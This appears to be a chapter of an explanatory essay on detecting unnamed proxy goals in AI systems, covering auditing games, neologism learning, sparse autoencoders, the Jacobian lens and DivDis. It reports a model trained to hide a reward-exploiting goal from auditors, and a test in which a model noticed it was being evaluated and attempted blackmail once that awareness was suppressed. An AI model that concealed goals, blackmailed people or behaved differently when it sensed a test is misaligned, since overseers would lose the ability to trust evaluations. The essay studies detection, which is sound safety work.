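The proxy goals that researchers documented in 2025 and 2026 can mostly be stated in plain words. Brown and Young's maze agents preferred particular colours and shapes. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to exploit systematic biases in reward models while concealing that it did so, then tested whether four teams of people could discover this goal. Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues later built a similar model that anyone can study, described in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (2025).

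The planted goal, "Exploit the biases of reward models, and hide it", is unusual but fits into one sentence of ordinary English. A planted goal almost has to be describable, because researchers must decide what it is, build training that produces it and judge whether an investigator has found it, all of which is very hard with a goal they cannot describe. The exercise can therefore show how well investigators find a describable goal when the model conceals it, but not whether training would produce describable goals if researchers didn't choose them.

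Proxies that arise by accident avoid that problem, but investigators are still more likely to find the ones they can describe. Suppose AI systems have acquired 100 proxy goals, half of which have names. Investigators find 40% of the named ones, because they know what to test for, and 2% of the others. They will document 20 named proxies and one unnamed one, so about 95% of the published cases will have names, although only half of all the proxies do. If 95 of the 100 had names, investigators finding them at the same rates would document 38 named proxies and most likely no unnamed ones. The two published records would look very similar, so a record made up mostly of named proxies is only weak evidence that most proxies have names.

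Investigators may also find an unnamed proxy and record it under a familiar name. Hewitt and colleagues warn that researchers are biased towards seeing humanlike concepts in models, including when they judge whether a model's concept of safety or sentiment matches their own. Once someone writes "the model seeks approval", readers will assume that the model's idea of approval is the usual one. CoinRun is a mild example, since "get to the end of the level" at first seemed an adequate description of the agent's goal.

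This selection effect is weaker in the adversarial experiments. A program can search for pictures that a classifier gets wrong without a description of the feature responsible, and this method found features that people cannot see. It also had advantages that investigators of a real system may lack, since people knew the right answer for each picture and the program could easily try thousands of small changes.

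## Finding and testing proxies that have no name

A test can expose a proxy goal even if no list of human concepts includes it. Testers must find a situation where the proxy and the intended goal favour different actions, and know which action the intended goal favours, but they don't need a word for the proxy. For example, nobody has described the hidden frog pattern in the relabelled photographs, but ordinary pictures were enough to show how often a classifier relied on this pattern instead of the visible object.

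Having a name for a proxy mainly helps testers find situations that distinguish it from the intended goal. Testers who suspect "move right" know to move the coin, but testers without a description have to search. If the two goals favour different actions in a fraction p of situations, the chance that n random situations include at least one of these is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, n has to be about 3/p, which is 300 tests if p is 1 in 100 and 300,000 if p is 1 in 100,000. A program can run 300,000 tests, but people can't judge that many results by hand.

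A failed test also shows only that something is wrong. If testers know the proxy is "move right", they can predict where else it will cause trouble. Otherwise, they can retrain the system on the failure, but they won't know whether they have removed the proxy or just taught the system to behave well in that one case.

### Making a new word

Hewitt and colleagues, who argue for inventing new words, or *neologisms*, also tested a way to make them. A language model first turns each word or piece of a word into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. The team added one new word to a model's vocabulary and trained only that word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before whenever the word is absent. Each training example had a prompt containing the new word and two responses, one that showed the concept the word was meant to name and one that did not. Training adjusted the embedding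 to favour the first response over the second.

They first used this to give human concepts to Gemma, a small Google model. Gemma was bad at writing to a required length, and in their tests it never wrote 400–600 or 600–1,000 words when asked to. When they replaced "ensure" in the request with a new word trained on responses of the right length, it wrote the requested length much more often.

Another word stood for diversity. The team repeatedly asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing would find a given number within 10 guesses 69% of the time, but Gemma nearly always chose 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses found it only about 20% of the time. The new word made the guesses much more varied.

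The experiment most relevant to proxies went in the opposite direction, from the model to people. Gemma wrote several responses to each instruction and then scored them. The team trained a new word on the highest- and lowest-scoring responses to stand for whatever Gemma counts as "good". When they asked for a tiramisu recipe that was extremely "good" in this sense, Gemma wrote an effusive, richly worded one. When they asked for one that was extremely *not* "good", Gemma refused to give a recipe. The two kinds of response averaged 3.8 and 3.2, respectively, on Gemma's own five-point scale.

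This suggests a way to test for a proxy without describing it. To check whether a system's idea of a good answer differs from people's, testers can use the new word to ask for extreme examples and look for any that people would rate badly. The tiramisu example uncovered nothing strange, since most people would also dislike a refusal. The difference in scores is also small, partly because Gemma gives nearly everything a 4.

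### Asking the model what the word means

In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) then asked whether a model can explain a word it has learned this way. They trained a version of Gemma with about 4 billion parameters on words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, wrong answers and single-sentence answers, using 2,100 examples per word. They then questioned Gemma about each word, and a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, condensed the replies into a description.

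A model's account of itself could be pure invention, so the team checked it with what they call *plug-in evaluation*. They replaced the new word in the prompt with its description and measured whether the model still behaved the same way. The score was

gap closed = (score with the word or description − ordinary score) / (score of the training examples − ordinary score).

For instance, if ordinary answers score 1 for flattery, the training examples score 9, and a description produces answers that score 7, the description closes 6 of the 8 points, or 75% of the gap. On average, the new words closed 92% of the gap and the written descriptions closed 83%. The best single-word synonym Gemma gave closed only 39%.

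Hubinger suggested that AI systems could help people interpret a model, and plug-in evaluation is one way to check those systems' reports. But a description can pass the evaluation without being right. The description for "wrong answers" closed 127% of the gap, more than the word itself did. It called for replies that were confused or unhelpful, or that consisted of a random word or a string of characters. Such replies are wrong, but they are a poor account of what it means to answer a question incorrectly. The evaluation shows only that a description changes one chosen score, not that it means the same thing as the word.

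Gemma offered a stranger synonym, "lack", for the new word it had learned from single-sentence answers. When the team asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's answers fell from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median length of Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers from 37 sentences to 4, although that model had never been trained on the new word. Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a *machine-only synonym*. A tester who found "lack" in a written description of a proxy would probably misread it, and checking with a second model would not help if both models understood the word in the same unexpected way.

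People could already describe all seven concepts. The team came closer to an unnamed concept with a word for answers to which Gemini assigns a higher probability than a reference answer. The selection rule is simple, but the answers' common features are much harder to describe. When asked with the new word, the model produced a more probable answer 67% of the time, compared with 28% when the prompt contained five examples instead.

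This word probably partly meant "keep it short", because 63% of the answers it produced were also short. When the team asked for answers that were both probable and full of numbers, only 4% were short, but the success rate for probability dropped to 24%. So it isn't clear how much else the word meant. Even so, the experiment shows that people can get answers with a certain property before they can describe that property.

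New words can therefore capture describable concepts and possibly teachable ones, since people could study the responses a word produces as examples. Nobody in either study tried to teach people a concept from such responses, whereas Schut and colleagues used chess puzzles to do so. The method can also make a model display a concept that nobody can learn, but people would then have to judge the results without understanding what links them. The main limitation is that somebody must first find a set of examples for each word, so the work grows with the number of concepts the testers investigate, though not with the number of features the model contains.

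### Taking features from the model's activity

A sparse autoencoder can produce a list of features without anyone first supplying examples of a concept. It is a small separate network that learns to rebuild a model's internal activity from a large stock of directions. If x is the activity at one point in a text, the autoencoder calculates

x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₘdₘ,

where the d's are the directions and the f's are their strengths. There are usually many more directions than numbers in x. Training reduces the squared error |x − x̂|² and also penalises large strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a direction most strongly, and they or another language model write a label for it.

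This can isolate a feature that has no name. People might still learn to recognise the feature from the examples that activate it most strongly. Even if they can't, testers can suppress its direction and see whether the system chooses a different action. They can also collect inputs where the feature is strong but the intended goal is not met, and see what the system does with them.

The rebuilt activity is never exactly the same as the original. Suppose x is (3, 4, 1) and the autoencoder produces (3, 4, 0). The remainder is (0, 0, 1), which accounts for 1/26, or about 4%, of the squared length of x. The remainder might be noise, a rare feature the autoencoder had no room for, or activity that doesn't divide into a few simple parts. A proxy that depended on the third number would be missing from the list of features.

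Even a remainder of 4% could matter, because a small part of a model's activity can have a large effect on what it does. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear case in Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model. The researchers split the model's representations of various concepts into two components, the smaller of which typically held only 6–7% of the variation. The model had to think of something in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. When the researchers swapped in the smaller component of a different item's representation, that item became one of the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping in the other component, which held about 93% of the variation, had this effect in only 5% of trials.

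### What a model can put into words

The smaller component in that experiment was the part that the model was in a position to put into words. Gurnee and colleagues found it with a tool they call the *Jacobian lens*. Let h(t) be the model's activity at one layer when it is at word t, and let z(t′) be its activity at the final layer at the same word or a later one. The lens uses

J = average of ∂z(t′)/∂h(t),

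which measures how much a small change in h(t) changes the final activity. The average covers many positions in 1,000 texts. Combining J with the model's output step gives one direction for every token in its vocabulary. Activity along the "spider" direction makes the model more likely, across many contexts, to say "spider" at some point.

The team asked the model how many legs the animal that spins webs has, and it answered 8. Partway through the calculation, the lens showed "spider", a word that was in neither the question nor the answer. When the team replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, the answer changed to 6.

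About 25 of these directions were active at any moment, and together they explained at most 10% of the variation in the model's activity beyond what random directions would explain. The team also compared the lens with the features from a sparse autoencoder. Excluding features that trigger the next word, only about 15% lined up with a few words in the vocabulary, even at the layer with the most matches.

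The remaining 85% of the model's features were mostly bookkeeping. One marked the first digit of a page range in an academic citation, and another marked the variable in a loop that counts down. People can easily describe both. The lens measures whether a feature is in a form that the model readily turns into speech, so the 85% figure doesn't show how many features people lack words for. The study also doesn't establish how the verbalizable share changes with model size, so it can't show whether more capable models have more features outside human concepts.

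A feature can also move into the verbalizable part when a task requires it. Language models can track the length of a line of text to break it in the right place. While the model was continuing a passage, the lens showed no numbers, and changing the count in the verbalizable part did not affect the line breaks. When the model was asked how long the line was, numbers appeared in the lens at 20 positions in the text, and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. Asking a model directly can therefore bring out something it normally uses without putting it into words, although in this case people already knew how to ask about the quantity.

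The important question for finding proxies is whether goals pass through the verbalizable part of the model. Gurnee and colleagues found that much of the model's multi-step reasoning does. In 90 questions that required an unstated intermediate step, swapping the verbalizable component of that step changed the answer as intended in 61% of cases, compared with 28% when they swapped the rest. When they also stopped the rest from feeding back into the verbalizable part, the 28% fell to 6%. A goal that enters into a model's reasoning about what to do would probably be visible in the lens.

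They looked for such traces in the model that researchers had trained to exploit the biases of reward models and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared among the lens's top 25 at the start of its responses, even on prompts unrelated to the goal, such as a multiplication problem. Neither word appeared in a comparison model without the planted goal. This is encouraging for a tester who doesn't know which proxy to look for, but a few ordinary words can describe this goal.

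The lens can also show when a behavioural test is misleading. In one test, an AI assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. Sonnet 4.5 did not attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, but in 71% of them it mentioned in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. The team then suppressed the directions for words such as "fake" and "fictional". Mentions of a test dropped to 3%, and the model attempted blackmail in 13 runs. Testers cannot use an action to tell the two goals apart if the system acts differently because it has recognised the test.

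Habits are harder to catch with such a lens. When Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French" inside the model and asked it for an author who wrote in the passage's language, it named a French author, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. They warn that training might likewise reinforce a bad behaviour until it runs automatically, without passing through the verbalizable part of the model. The lens might also miss a proxy like the CoinRun agent's habit of moving right.

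A more basic problem is that the lens has a direction only for tokens already in the vocabulary. It shows "blackmail" as "black", and "prompt injection" as two separate words that the reader has to put together. The team built an extension that covers about 12,700 common words, including those made of several tokens, and another that produces short phrases. These help with concepts that can be described, but a concept with no description could still appear as loosely related words, or as nothing recognisable. At some points in a text the team couldn't make sense of the lens's top words, and they don't know whether these were noise, concepts without a one-word name, or something real that they failed to recognise. These cases would be a good place to start looking for unnamed proxies, but nobody has yet studied them systematically.

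The lens takes little compute to use. Researchers calculate J once per model for each layer, and the compute needed to read it doesn't depend on how many features the model has. The percentages come from Anthropic's study of its own models, which outsiders can't inspect. The team has released its code, and Hugging Face's *J-Space* sets out to reproduce a small example on an open model. Such a reproduction is a useful check on the method, but it can't confirm the figures for Claude.

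### A list too long to test

Hewitt and colleagues object that exhaustively mapping a model's features would not scale, because larger models have more features. They add that even a complete map might not bring much understanding. Biologists have mapped every connection in the nervous system of a small worm, *C. elegans*, and still can't explain the worm's behaviour from the map alone.

The numbers support the first objection. One of the autoencoders that Gurnee and colleagues used had a million features for a single layer of one model. A person who spent a minute on each would need about 16,700 hours, or more than eight years of full-time work. A test that wrongly flagged 1% of harmless features would produce about 10,000 false alarms. A proxy could also depend on two features together, and a million features form about 500 billion pairs. The work this approach requires grows with the number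 of features, and it grows much faster for combinations.

Testers could narrow the search, though, by recording which features are active when the system makes an important choice, suppressing them one by one, and keeping those that change the choice. A program can do this without knowing what any feature means. If 20,000 of the million features are ever active during the relevant decisions and 200 of those change the outcome, people could study those 200 carefully, whether or not they had names for them.

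Suppressing a feature can also expose a proxy even when the two goals favour the same action. In a game like CoinRun, suppressing a feature for the end wall might disrupt an agent that was heading for the wall, even in levels where the coin was right beside it. But most features that affect a choice have legitimate uses. A model needs to represent walls to reach a coin, so a feature's influence makes it a candidate but doesn't prove that it is a goal. Shortening the list this way also leaves out the part of the activity that the autoencoder failed to reconstruct.

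### Training models to disagree

Developers can train several models that agree on the training data but disagree elsewhere, then examine those disagreements instead of listing features. Yoonho Lee, Huaxiu Yao and Chelsea Finn proposed one such method in 2022, DivDis (short for "diversify and disambiguate"). It trains one network with several outputs, or *heads*, each of which has to fit the labelled training examples. It also uses unlabelled examples, in which features that always appear together in the labelled ones may appear separately. Training penalises the heads if one head's answers on the unlabelled examples help to predict another's.

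A simplified version of CoinRun shows how this works. Suppose a classifier has to say whether a screen shows success, and every successful screen in training shows the player touching both the coin and the end wall, while every unsuccessful one shows neither. "Touching the coin" and "touching the wall" fit these labels equally well. The unlabelled collection has 100 screens:

| | Touching the wall | Not touching the wall |
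|---|---|---|
| **Touching the coin** | 25 | 25 |
| **Not touching the coin** | 25 | 25 |

If both heads learn to detect the coin, knowing one head's answer reveals the other's, and the penalty reaches its maximum of one bit. If one learns the coin and the other the wall, they agree on 50 screens and disagree on 50, so one answer gives no information about the other and the penalty is zero. Rewarding disagreement alone would be a mistake, because one head could reverse the other's answer on every unlabelled screen. The penalty prevents this because a reversed answer is as predictable as a copied one.

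A person then looks at a screen on which the heads disagree, such as one where the player touches the wall but not the coin, and decides whether it shows success. A single label is enough to choose between these two heads. The person needs to understand the intended goal, but not what either head detects. If the wall were replaced by a texture that nobody could see, the heads would still disagree on the same screens, and the same label would still be enough to choose between them.

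Lee and colleagues reported that DivDis found classifiers based on robust features in image and language tasks where the training labels fitted more than one rule. To choose among DivDis's classifier heads, they used a few extra labels or inspected what the heads responded to.

This method can detect proxies based on concepts people can describe, concepts they could be taught and even concepts nobody could learn, as long as people can judge the cases where the heads disagree. The work required depends on the number of heads and labels, so it doesn't automatically grow with the number of features in the model. But two heads can expose only two of the rules that fit the data. If 50 features all predict the training labels, developers may need many more heads, and even then every head may miss the feature that matters. Training will tend to find the easiest differences first, but this matters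 less because the system under test came from a similar process and probably also learned something easy.

The heads show which rules training could produce, but the system may have learned a different one. To find out, developers would have to run the system on the cases where the heads' outputs differ. For an agent, they would also need to train several agents or reward models instead of several classifiers, which could be very expensive with a large model.

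The unlabelled examples are a stricter limit. If the coin is next to the wall in every screen collected, the heads can become independent only by differing in ways unrelated to coins or walls. Developers could generate unusual situations to avoid this, but they are most likely to vary what they have already thought of. A program that makes random changes is less restricted by human concepts, though most of the situations it produces may be meaningless.

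Someone also has to decide which head is right. This is easy for a coin or a dog, and in chess the result of the game can settle many disagreements even when grandmasters can't. It is much harder if two versions of a system recommend different drugs for a disease that no doctor fully understands. Testers would know where the two versions disagree, but they might have to wait years for clinical trial results to learn which one to trust.
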